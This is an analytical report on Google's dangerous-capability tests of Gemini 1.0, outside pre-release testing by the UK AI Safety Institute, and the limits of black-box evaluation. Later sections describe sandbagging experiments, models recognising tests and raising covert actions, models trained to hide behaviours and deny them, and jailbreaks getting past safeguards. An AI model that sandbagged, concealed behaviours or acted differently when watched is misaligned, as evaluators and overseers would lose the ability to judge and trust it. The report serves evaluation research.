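Google's main test of hacking skill used capture-the-flag challenges, a common exercise for security trainees. Someone hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system with deliberate weaknesses, and the player has to exploit a weakness to read it. Success is easy to score because the player either produces the flag or doesn't. Google tested Gemini Advanced and the API versions of Pro and Ultra, and gave them a Bash shell, which let them control a computer with typed commands.

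Gemini Advanced and the API version of Ultra could solve "various entry-level, tactical challenges", but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. Google didn't mention Pro among the models that solved the easier challenges, which suggests that Pro did worse. The table doesn't give the number of challenges that any model attempted or solved, so "struggled" could mean that Ultra solved one hard challenge in ten or none.

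In a second test, the models had to find security flaws in the source code of individual functions and recognise which changes to a program were security fixes. Google called the accuracy on both tasks "notably low", which is hard to interpret without knowing how common the flaws were. If 5 functions out of 100 have a flaw, a model that calls every function safe is 95% accurate but finds none of the flaws. A model that flags all 5 flawed functions and 20 sound ones is only 80% accurate, but it would be much more useful to an attacker, who would have to search only 25 functions instead of 100.

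### Persuasion and deception

To test persuasion and deception, Google had people talk one-on-one with Pro and Ultra. In some cases the models deceived or influenced people, "but the overall results were mixed".

The first half of that verdict matters more, because it shows that the models could do this at least some of the time. The mixed overall result doesn't change that, particularly for a crime such as fraud, where the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. A program that deceives 2% of the people it contacts will deceive 200 if it contacts 10,000.

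"Mixed" could describe several quite different outcomes. Ultra may have succeeded where Pro failed, or both models may have been good at one kind of persuasion and bad at another. The studies may also have been too small to give a clear answer. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people changed their minds after talking to a model, while 20 out of 100 did so after talking to a person. The standard error of the 10-point difference is

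√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.06

or about 6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the same difference would be about five standard errors and very hard to dismiss. The table gives neither the number of participants nor any comparison with human persuaders.

### Self-proliferation and situational awareness

Two rows of the table concern what a model might do on its own initiative or with little supervision. Self-proliferation means that an AI system obtains resources such as money or computers, and improves itself, without human help. An agent is a program that repeatedly gets an action from a model, carries it out, and gives the model the result. Google built agents from Pro and Ultra and gave them difficult tasks relevant to self-proliferation. It did not find that the agents were "close to succeeding on most such tasks".

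The word "most" means the agents may have succeeded, or nearly succeeded, on some tasks, which Google did not identify. "Close" is also ambiguous, because success on a long task can rise suddenly. If a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). At 95% per step, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. An agent that nearly always fails may therefore need only a modest improvement to succeed more often than not, and a developer can anticipate this only by recording how many steps the agent completes.

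Google tested Pro and Ultra for situational awareness, meaning whether they could work out facts about the computer systems around them and change those systems when they had an incentive to. A model with this ability might, for example, bypass the software meant to restrict it. Google found that "without hints, the models were generally incapable of noticing such opportunities".

That wording implies that Google also ran the test with hints, but the table has no result for those runs. The missing result matters because a model that fails to notice an opportunity to change its surroundings may still be able to use one that someone points out. A model that could do this would already have most of the skill, and a malicious user could supply the hint. "Generally" also suggests that there were exceptions.

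Both results depend on how well Google had prepared the models to use tools. Elsewhere in the report, Google compared an early API version of Pro with the same model after fine-tuning on examples of tool use. The tuned version, which could use tools, scored 80.1% on the GSM8K mathematics test, up from 69.7%, and 41.8% on MATH, up from 30.7%. The table doesn't show whether the agents ran on models with such tuning. Without it, they may have done worse than they would have with it.

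### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information

The last row describes three tests:

- For biological, radiological and nuclear information, Google wrote 50 adversarial questions for each area, and experts judged the models' answers. They considered, for example, how accurate an answer was and how much use a non-expert could make of it.
- Google also gave an unspecified Gemini model multiple-choice questions about the same three areas, to test its knowledge.
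- For chemical information, Google graded the answers of Gemini Advanced and the API version of Ultra to more than 360 closed questions about the hazards of chemicals, with no human raters.

Google judged that the models would probably not give out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) information "that would lead to catastrophic harm". It gave a single conclusion for all four areas and published no scores.

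The verdict is about what the models provide, which depends on how often they refuse to answer as well as on what information they contain. If a model refuses a dangerous question, an expert will rate the response as useless to an attacker, although the model may be capable of answering. Without the number of refusals, a reader can't tell whether the models lacked the information or were trained to withhold it.

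Safety training did not reliably prevent harmful responses. During adversarial testing of Ultra, Google's staff found that simple tricks made early versions comply with requests involving violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google wrote that it mitigated the problem in later models. But when it tested the API version of Ultra against its safety policies, it still found weaknesses under mild attack, and strong attacks succeeded more often. Google did not date the CBRN tests, so it's unclear whether they came before or after the mitigation.

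Fifty questions per area is also a small number for ruling out a rare but serious failure. Even if none of the 50 answers was dangerous, and Google did not claim this, the true rate could be several percent. The highest rate *p* that would still produce 50 harmless answers in a row 5% of the time is given by

(1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. This calculation treats the questions as a random sample of what an attacker might ask. Google chose them to be adversarial, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower, but a determined attacker can rephrase a question many times.

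Google's chemical test did not include Pro, the only one of the two larger models that the public could use in December 2023. It also relied on closed questions, so nobody judged whether the models would write out usable instructions. Pro gave Lu and colleagues accurate instructions for making chemical compounds, a kind of answer that Google's test did not examine. Those instructions don't contradict Google's verdict, which covers only catastrophic harm.

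### What a reader would need

The only quantities in the table are the numbers of questions Google asked: 50 per area and more than 360 on chemicals. The table gives no scores for the models' answers. The next table lists what a reader would need in order to check each verdict.

| Google's verdict | What a reader would need |
|---|---|
| Ultra solved entry-level hacking challenges; all models struggled with longer ones | Number of challenges at each level; attempts and successes for each model; time a human professional takes |
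| Accuracy in finding flaws and security fixes was "notably low" | Score for each model; share of the code samples that had a flaw; score of existing flaw-finding software |
| Persuasion results were "mixed" | What each study tried to make people believe or do; number of participants; results for a comparison group; separate results for Pro and Ultra |
| Agents were not close to succeeding on most self-proliferation tasks | Number and general type of tasks; runs per task; steps completed; tools and time allowed |
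| Without hints, models generally missed chances to change their surroundings | Number of runs with and without hints; how much the hints gave away; what happened in the exceptions |
| Models were unlikely to provide information leading to catastrophic harm | Experts' ratings and how far they agreed; number of refusals; scores on the closed questions; what a non-expert could find with a search engine |

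For every row, a reader would also need to know exactly which version of the model was tested and whether safety filters were on. Google specified API models or Gemini Advanced for the hacking and chemical tests. For persuasion, self-proliferation and situational awareness, it wrote only "Gemini Pro and Ultra models", and each name covers several differently tuned versions. The model card for Ultra, a standard summary at the end of the report, refers readers back to the section that contains the table.

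*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires at minimum that a developer name the capability each test measures and the threat it is meant to help assess. The description of the threat must cover the type of attacker, how they would misuse the model, and the model abilities that would make this possible. For full credit, the developer must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and point out any major limits on its relevance to that threat.

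Google's table would fall short of the standard's minimum. It names the capabilities, and the question about non-experts suggests the type of attacker, but the table does not describe how someone would misuse the model. Google could not have followed the standard, which appeared well over a year after the table, but it still helps show which gaps matter most. Google's readers cannot judge whether 50 biology questions are relevant without being told what the imagined attacker already knows and still has to find out.

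### Whether the tests came before release

The dates matter because a test finished after a model's launch can't inform the decision to release it, though it can warn about the next model. Google's reports don't establish whether it finished testing Pro before launch. On 6 December 2023, the day Pro went live in Bard, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google had "conducted novel research" into risks such as cyber-offence, persuasion and autonomy. They gave no results and did not say which models the research had covered. In the first version of the technical report, published the same day, Google mentioned "ongoing testing for dangerous capabilities". Google kept that phrase in the updated version, so the word "ongoing" doesn't prove that the tests of Pro were unfinished.

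The evidence for Ultra is better, and Google probably ran at least some of the dangerous-capability tests on it before the public could use it. Google was still carrying out safety checks on Ultra in December. When it launched Gemini Advanced on 8 February 2024, it wrote that it had done "extensive trust and safety checks" beforehand, and referred readers to the updated technical report for details. Google did not specifically mention the dangerous-capability tests in the launch post, and the table has no dates.

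Even a test before launch may have used a different version from the one released. Google checked every post-trained checkpoint that went into its products against its safety policies, which cover matters such as hate speech and medical advice. It ran the dangerous-capability tests only on "certain checkpoints with greater or new capabilities". This is a sensible use of limited staff, because a minor update is unlikely to make a model good at hacking if it was poor at it before. But it means Google never promised to test each released version. For example, the table has no separate entry for the new version of Pro that reached Bard in January 2024.

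A developer can partly solve this problem by testing its strongest model first. If Ultra fails a task after a thorough attempt, the smaller Pro will probably fail it too. The same reasoning would apply to Nano, which went onto phones on 6 December and is not in the table. Google could have used this argument, since it already had benchmark scores for Ultra when it released Pro, but the reports don't show that it did.

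### How much a developer should publish

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of these tests secret. An attacker could learn what to ask from a list of the biology questions that a model answered well, and could use a transcript of a successful deception as a script for fraud. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because the test may end up in the training data of later models. This matters to a developer that relies on the same tests for early warning over several years.

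These reasons apply to the questions, the prompts and the models' answers, but not to most of what is missing from the table. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of people in a persuasion study, the date of a test, or the fact that a model solved 6 of 20 hacking challenges. Some totals may be more sensitive. A high score in one narrow branch of biology, for example, could show an attacker where the model is most helpful. A developer could avoid this by combining results into broader categories.

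In the same report, Google had already published scores for its private programming test, Natural2Code, without the questions. It also reported that 164 employees in 24 countries had submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations in adversarial testing of Gemini Advanced. By 2025 Google was publishing more about its CBRN tests. For *Gemini 2.5*, it ran each set of multiple-choice questions 100 times with the answers shuffled and reported the average score.

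Brief verdicts are also a particular problem for early warning. Outsiders need a number for each model, measured in the same way, to track how quickly the danger is growing. The table on Gemini 1.0 gave them no number to compare later models against. If the next model "struggled" with the same hacking challenges, Google could compare the two from its own records, but readers could not tell whether the new model had solved twice as many as Ultra or the same number.

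## Outside groups' tests of Gemini Ultra

Google also let some outside groups test Ultra before its release. Google's updated technical report describes the terms of their access in some detail but doesn't name the groups or give any of their findings. The UK government's AI Safety Institute appears to have tested Ultra before release as well, though most of the evidence comes from press reports citing anonymous sources.

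### The terms of access

In the launch-day version of the report, Google described the programme in one short paragraph. It said that "partners outside of Google" were stress-testing the models to find blind spots and reporting periodically to the Google DeepMind team. In the updated version, Google called them "independent external groups" and added that they were a small set, that the work had begun in 2023, and that Google's governance groups also received the results.

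Google chose the groups for their expertise in areas that governments had recently listed as priorities, for example in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a summit in England in November 2023. The areas were:

- autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help
- CBRN risks
- cyber capabilities and cybersecurity
- societal risks, such as unfair treatment of some groups of people, political bias and factual errors

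Persuasion and situational awareness, which Google tested itself, are not on this list, though the list may be incomplete.

The groups had black-box access to a December 2023 checkpoint of Ultra's API version "over a number of weeks". Depending on the test, they could send large batches of questions through Vertex AI or type into a chat window. This let them run automated tests on Ultra that the public could run only on Pro. If they started on 1 December and finished before Gemini Advanced launched on 8 February, they had just under ten weeks. That is enough time to run automated question sets and have experts probe the model by hand, but it is tight for a study that must recruit people and compare those who use the model with those who don't.

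Google did not give the groups the weights, the pre-trained model or any way to search the training data. So if Ultra correctly explained a difficult laboratory step, a group couldn't check whether the explanation came straight from a document in the training data.

The groups could adjust some of the settings that control how the model picks each token. The best known is temperature. A low temperature makes the model favour its likeliest options even more strongly. If there are two options and one has probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

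*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>)

A reader would need to know a group's sampling settings to interpret its results. If the first token of Ultra's answer to a dangerous question decides whether it refuses or complies, and it complies 5% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would comply about 0.3% of the time at 0.5. A tester who asked 100 times would see about five harmful answers at the higher temperature and probably none at the lower one. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the model picks only from the most likely tokens that together reach 90% probability, so here it would always refuse.

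### What the groups decided and what Google decided

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which groups took part | Google |
| Scope of the tests | Google gave each group guidance |
| Methods and prompts | The groups |
| Version of Ultra and length of access | Google |
| Safety filters | Google had them on by default; groups using the API could turn some down or off |
| Written reports | The groups, independently of Google |
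| What went into the technical report | Google |

Because the groups controlled their own methods and prompts, they could look for problems that Google's staff hadn't thought of. Google's internal experts were available to give input when needed. Their advice could have saved the groups from technical mistakes, such as the scoring and prompt problems that complicated the Carnegie Mellon study of Pro, but it could also have steered them towards tests that Google had already run.

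Independent reports do little for the public if only the company can read them. If four groups had found nothing worrying and a fifth had found that Ultra gave useful help with a cyberattack, the technical report would read the same as if all five had found nothing. Readers also can't judge whether Google chose demanding testers, because they don't know who the testers were. Google did not say whether the groups were free to publish their reports.

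Google had reasons to withhold some details, particularly about weapons, but those reasons hardly apply to the groups' names. Google promised to share key findings from external tests in later reports. By December 2025, it was naming some of the outside organisations that tested its newer models, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode (Google DeepMind, 2025).

### Why Google kept the filters on

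Google wanted outside groups to do most of their testing with safety filters on, so that they would see what an end user would see. It was also "keen to test more than just model-level safety".

This is a sensible way to test a product's safety, since testers can find dangerous requests that the filters miss or harmless ones that they block. But as with Pro's blocked translations, a blocked response about a pathogen doesn't show whether Ultra could have answered correctly. Groups using the API could turn off some filters, but the model's safety training could still make it refuse.

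By contrast, Google ran its own tests of content such as hate speech and medical advice without filters "to understand the safety profile of the model itself". Testing without filters matters even more for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may find a way around a filter, and a developer may later loosen it.

Google's internal security testers also simulated attackers ranging from an unskilled person willing to spend several hours on an attack to experts who could fine-tune the model. An outside group with black-box access could not fine-tune Ultra, so it could not test how much of the model's cautious behavior would remain after fine-tuning.

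### The version they tested

The external groups tested the API version of Ultra, not the chat-tuned version in Gemini Advanced. The two versions probably had much the same knowledge of chemistry or hacking, but they could differ in which requests they refused, and Gemini Advanced had its own safety filters. The tests therefore applied most directly to the safety of the API, which only customers on Google's allowlist could use.

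Google was also still tuning Ultra in December. Its internal security testers, like the outside groups, worked on a December 2023 checkpoint of the API version, possibly the same one, and Google wrote that it fixed weaknesses those testers had found in early versions. Testing an unfinished model helps developers find problems in time to fix them. But the final version may have been safer than the one the outside groups tested, or may have had new problems. The groups would have had to repeat their tests on the release version to find out, and Google did not report that they did.

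### The outside testers of Gemini Advanced

Google separately recruited outsiders to test Gemini Advanced.

| Testers | Number | Recruitment | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority User Program | 120 "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders" | Not stated | Safety and tone, functions, coding, following instructions, factual accuracy |
| Power users | 50 | Through an outside vendor | A range of areas |
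| Security testers | Not stated | Through a partner agency | Prompt injection, jailbreaking, security flaws in the user interface |

The first two groups mainly gave product feedback. Members of the Priority User Program commented through the chat interface, and Google interviewed some of them in depth. Experienced users are good at noticing when a chatbot misreads instructions or lectures them, but 170 of them are unlikely to establish whether it could help someone make a weapon, because that takes specialist knowledge and planned tests.

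The security testers' work was closer to a safety evaluation. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get around the model's restrictions. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page, so that it follows those instead of the user's. Both test the product's defences. Google published no results from any of the three groups.

Most of the people who tried Gemini Advanced before launch worked for Google. Google reported that tens of thousands of employees produced about 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours of an internal trial. It also brought some external experts into its security testing to work alongside its staff. Google organised this work itself, so none of these people had the independence of the groups testing the API version.

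### What the UK government was promised

The UK's arrangement with Google began before Gemini was announced. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2023, and all three agreed to let the government test their latest models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies had committed to "early or priority access", but the government and the companies had not yet settled what that would mean in practice.

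The government first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then demand them too. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

The government also worried that the companies would watch its tests, because a company that knew the questions could tune its model to hide unsafe behaviour. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. In its technical report, Google did not mention any similar protection for the external groups.

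The government's testers asked about harmless substitutes to avoid using secrets. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that a model that can give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one. Questions about a harmless virus are also probably less likely to trigger a refusal or a filter, so the method tests general laboratory skill fairly well even with black-box access. It can't show whether the model knows facts specific to the dangerous virus.

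In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement dated 2 November, the countries and companies at the Bletchley summit, including Google and Google DeepMind, recognised the importance of working together on tests of the next generation of models. The statement did not specify what access a company would give, for how long, or what would happen if a test found something dangerous. At the summit, the UK launched the AI Safety Institute to carry out such tests.

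### Conflicting accounts of the government's test

On 13 December 2023, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had evaluated some earlier models but not the next generation, "because they are not ready to be evaluated yet" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Gemini Pro had been running in Bard for a week by then, and its API opened the same day. Either Donelan didn't count Pro as next-generation or the institute had not tested it before release. Her answer also means that any government test of Ultra before its public launch on 8 February 2024 probably took place in the eight weeks after the hearing.

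Later official statements confirm that tests took place but don't name Ultra. On 5 February, three days before Gemini Advanced launched, the institute's chair wrote that the institute had started pre-deployment testing "on models from leading AI companies" (Hogarth, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). A day later, a summary by the trade body techUK, *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), named Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples of those companies. Hogarth's report had not linked either company to a particular test.

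The Financial Times reported that month on the institute's dealings with the companies, but only one of two brief accounts from the time reported that the institute was testing Ultra. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* gave Ultra as an example of the unreleased models being tested. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, an unofficial copy of a Verge item on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reported only that the institute had begun testing existing models and had access to unreleased ones like Ultra, which does not mean it had completed a test of them. Both accounts reported that the companies were pressing the institute to clarify how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a problem.

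In March 2024, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024) announced that the AI Safety Institute had conducted the first evaluations by any government of "frontier AI models before and after release". In May, the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) referred back to that announcement but mentioned tests on only "a frontier model" before deployment. Both statements could be true if the institute had tested one model before release and others afterwards.

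In May, Computer Weekly reported that the same parliamentary committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to access unreleased models. The committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested. In November, *Our First Year*, by the institute's director and its chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, gave a total of 16 models and named Google DeepMind among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. It did not identify the models or specify how many of the tests came before release.

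TIME published the clearest account in January 2025. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the magazine that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra before its public launch, which TIME presented as previously unreported. TIME also wrote that the institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, as both companies had confirmed in their own documents. Those two models came out after the March 2024 Budget, so the single model in the institute's May report may well have been Ultra. But TIME wrote that the institute had tested "at least three" models before launch, so the model in the May report could have been a different one.

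These accounts make it likely that the institute tested Ultra before the public could use it. The concern in Parliament is consistent with this, because the institute could have had access to Ultra but not to other companies' unreleased models. It is unknown whether the institute was one of the outside groups in Google's technical report. The topics and dates fit, but Google's published terms may not have applied to the institute if it had a separate agreement.

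### What the government's test can support

Two of TIME's three sources said that the test found "no significant previously unknown risks". This is the only reported result of an outside safety test of Ultra before release. It is weaker than a finding that Ultra was safe, because the institute could still have confirmed risks that Google already knew about, such as Ultra's vulnerability to jailbreaks. The sources did not explain what counted as significant.

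The AI Safety Institute (2024) published a description of its methods the day after Gemini Advanced launched. It wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it was not responsible for companies' release decisions. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks confidently, and that some of the experiments needed for more confidence could be done only inside the companies, given the access available at the time.

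The short period before release also limited what the institute could do. It listed four methods: automated question sets, probing by experts, tests of AI agents, and studies of whether a model helps people complete harmful tasks better than existing tools such as internet search. It is not publicly known which of these it used on Ultra, which checkpoint it tested, or whether the filters were on.

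In April 2024 the institute tested several publicly available models and found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat their safeguards. It did not name the models in its progress report, so these results can't be attributed to Gemini.

The US government had less documented access to Gemini in this period. TIME reported that the American AI Safety Institute signed agreements in August 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but the article mentioned no such agreement with Google.

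The UK institute keeps its methods confidential so nobody can game the tests, and Ilott and Leung wrote that it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. It also keeps secret which models it has tested. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether the institute had received newer models from other companies before release, the minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

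## How limited access affects what a dangerous-capability test can show

TIME's sources said the government's test of Ultra found no significant new risks. This result could mean Ultra lacked dangerous abilities, or that it had some and the testers failed to bring them out. Testers with limited access often can't tell which, and neither can anyone who reads their conclusions.

### Successes and failures

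In a dangerous-capability test, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a test computer without help, it can break into that kind of computer, even if it failed a hundred times before. A failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with that prompt, those tools and that amount of time.

More attempts help, but no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. That paper is a review and argument with no experiments of its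 own, but this point follows from logic.

### What a run of failures rules out

The usual further assumption is that the attempts are independent and that the model has the same chance of success, *p*, on each. The calculation for Google's sets of 50 weapons questions then extends to any number of failures, *n*. The highest success rate that would still produce *n* failures in a row 5% of the time is

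*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a model fails all 10 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 26%. After 50 failures and no successes, the bound is about 6%. It is roughly 3/*n* for *n* attempts, so a tester who wants to rule out success rates above 1% needs about 300 failures and no successes.

These limits apply only to the conditions of the test. The model's true success rate, meaning its rate with the best prompts and tools and no refusals, can be much higher. Here is an invented example. A model answers 80% of the prompts, while refusals or filters stop the other 20%. The tester's methods are decent but not the best, so on the prompts it does answer, the model succeeds half as often as it could. If its true success rate is *r*, the tester will see successes at a rate of

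0.8 × 0.5 × *r* = 0.4*r*

Ten failures in ten attempts limit 0.4*r* to 26%, so *r* could be as high as 65%. With ideal methods and no refusals, a model with an *r* of 65% would fail all ten attempts in about one test in 30,000. Under the conditions of the example, it would do so in one test in 20.

| Failures in a row | Highest success rate under the test's conditions | Highest true success rate in the invented example |
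|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 50 | 6% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5% |

If the test conditions reduce a model's success rate to a quarter of its true value, ten failures in a row cannot rule out any true success rate at the 95% confidence level. Even a model with a true success rate of 100% would fail all ten attempts more than 5% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that refusals are unrelated to the content of the question. A model will tend to refuse the most dangerous questions, so a tester may collect many answers to harmless questions and none to the ones that matter. The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful too. If a model always succeeds at half of the tasks in some area and always fails at the other half, a tester who tries one task ten times has an even chance of seeing ten failures.

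Outsiders rarely know either of the two factors in the example. An API may report that a filter blocked a prompt, and filters can block many prompts, as they did with Pro's translations. But a model can also refuse by giving a vague or incomplete answer, which looks like ignorance. The other factor is even harder to determine, because the tester would have to know how well the model does with the best methods, which the test was supposed to find out. At best, a tester can find a stronger method and measure how much the score rises.

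### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brings out of a model and what the model can do. It affects developers as well as outsiders, because a developer measures what its own prompts, tools and fine-tuning budget could bring out, and someone with more computing power or better ideas may get further. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound on the model's ability, along with the conditions of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, says that without those conditions, a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

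One source of the gap is how much computation testers let a model use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), compares AI agents' scores across a range of token budgets. Agents solved around 8% of the institute's short hacking tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tests by about 25%. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished until it had at least 30 million tokens.

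The computation an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the tasks that worry people most. AISI estimated the length of hacking task, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. It was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so a developer that relies on small budgets for early warning will underestimate how fast the danger is growing.

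This part of the gap was probably smaller for Ultra. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. It also found that on one set of health questions, where a model can't easily check its own work, extra computation stopped helping before the usual budget ran out. Ultra could also process only about 32,000 tokens at once. But better tools did help Gemini 1.0. Pro scored higher in mathematics after it was tuned for tool use.

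### Versions without refusals, reasoning and probabilities

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods ranging from careful prompts to external tools. Many of these methods work with black-box access, but others depend on what the developer provides.

The simplest addition is a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Developers can turn off the filters around a model and supply a "helpful-only" version, tuned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. In the invented example, this would raise the share of prompts answered from 80% to nearly 100%, and ten failures would then put the upper limit on the true rate at 52% instead of 65%. The gain is modest because the tester's methods still bring out only half of the model's ability. It is much larger for questions about weapons, where a model may refuse nearly everything.

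Reasoning traces, the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering, help explain why the model failed a test. A trace can show that the model found the answer and withheld it, or that it misread the required format. Ultra's testers could ask for written reasoning and read it as part of the answer. Many newer models reason in a separate text that users see only in summary, so testers have to ask the developer for the full text.

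A tester who can see a model's output probabilities can measure how likely a rare answer is without waiting for it to appear. If a model answers a question correctly one time in a thousand, the tester would have to ask it about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the correct answer at least once. With the probabilities, the tester can read off 0.1% after one query. This works well when the answer is a letter or a single word, but less well for a page of instructions, because the same correct page can be worded in many ways, each with a tiny probability.

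### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

With fine-tuning, a tester can check whether a model has knowledge that its developer trained it not to show. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of a small open model, Llama 3 8B, each trained with one of eight methods to suppress hazardous knowledge of biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of change to the model itself, and scored the results on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

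The original model scored 70%. A version made with the most successful suppression method scored 26%, about what a model would score by guessing (25%). The best prompts raised this to 28%, and the best change to the model raised it to 66%. The prompts therefore recovered about 7% of the knowledge that changing the model recovered ((28 − 25) / (66 − 25)), far less than the half assumed in the invented example. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. On 60, it did at least as well as a set of unpublished attacks from AISI.

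The extra training probably uncovered biology the models already knew rather than teaching it to them, since the same changes raised the original model's score by only one point, from 70% to 71%. One suppression method resisted these changes, with a score of 36% after the best one, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model often couldn't write fluently. All the models were small and came from the same family, so the size of the effect in a model like Ultra is unknown.

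Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether examiners could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. One team prepared five models. It trained two to perform like a weaker model unless the input contained a secret signal. The other three did not sandbag, though some had odd habits, such as using double negatives. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their activations, but was not allowed to train them.

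The examiners judged one model out of five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that only Cedar, which was hiding its abilities on every test, was fit for release. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. When they trained Cedar on a single worked example of a test question, its score rose so sharply that they confidently identified it as hiding its abilities. They still judged only two of the five models correctly.

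Lack of time was part of the problem. The second dishonest model, Oak, hid only its hacking skills, and the examiners never got round to training it on a hacking task. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had earlier found that a few good demonstrations often restored a hidden ability, even when they came from a restricted domain. In the later experiment, however, training on other subjects didn't expose a model that hid just one skill.

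The experiment used five models and one team of examiners, too few to estimate how often such tests work. It also didn't cleanly compare black-box access with deeper access, because the examiners could look at activations from the start. The dishonest models had been built to deceive, whereas the published reports on Ultra contain no sign that Ultra was deceptive. The experiment is more relevant to Ultra as evidence that a skilled team could spend 160 hours prompting a model and still badly misjudge its abilities.

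### Looking inside the model

Activations can sometimes reveal what a model's answers don't. In Taylor's experiment, a simple detector for signs of deception in the activations correctly singled out Cedar. But it also reacted to double negatives in other models, and the examiners didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

Evidence from 2026 also suggests that models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 0.8% of cases, while internal signals suggested it in 6.5%. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, had worked with OpenAI on a related experiment with the model o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from o3's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2%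 to 24.2%. These figures concern what models tend to do rather than what they can do, so they don't show that models do worse on tests of skill when they notice them. Apollo Research also has an interest in the conclusion, since it would receive the deeper access it recommends.

In one large comparison, however, the best black-box tools exposed hidden behaviours more often than any white-box tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses about the behaviour each time. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best results, up to 58.0%, came from black-box tools in which another model wrote a wide variety of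 prompts. White-box tools helped with some models, but one reduced the overall rate to 22.3%.

Access to internals is only useful to an examiner who can interpret them, and better prompts may help more. The comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues doesn't contradict the results on fine-tuning, because their investigator could not retrain the models. The investigator was also looking for a tendency, which may show up in ordinary conversation, while a tester of dangerous capabilities wants to know the most a model can do. Some of the black-box tools controlled parts of the input that chat products normally fix, so users of those products could not have applied them.

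### Information and time

Even full access to a model can't answer some questions, such as whether an answer came straight from a document in the training data. Knowing what the developer has already tested helps outsiders choose different tests. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings to fine-tune a model, so an outsider who gets the model without those settings may waste most of the available time finding them again.

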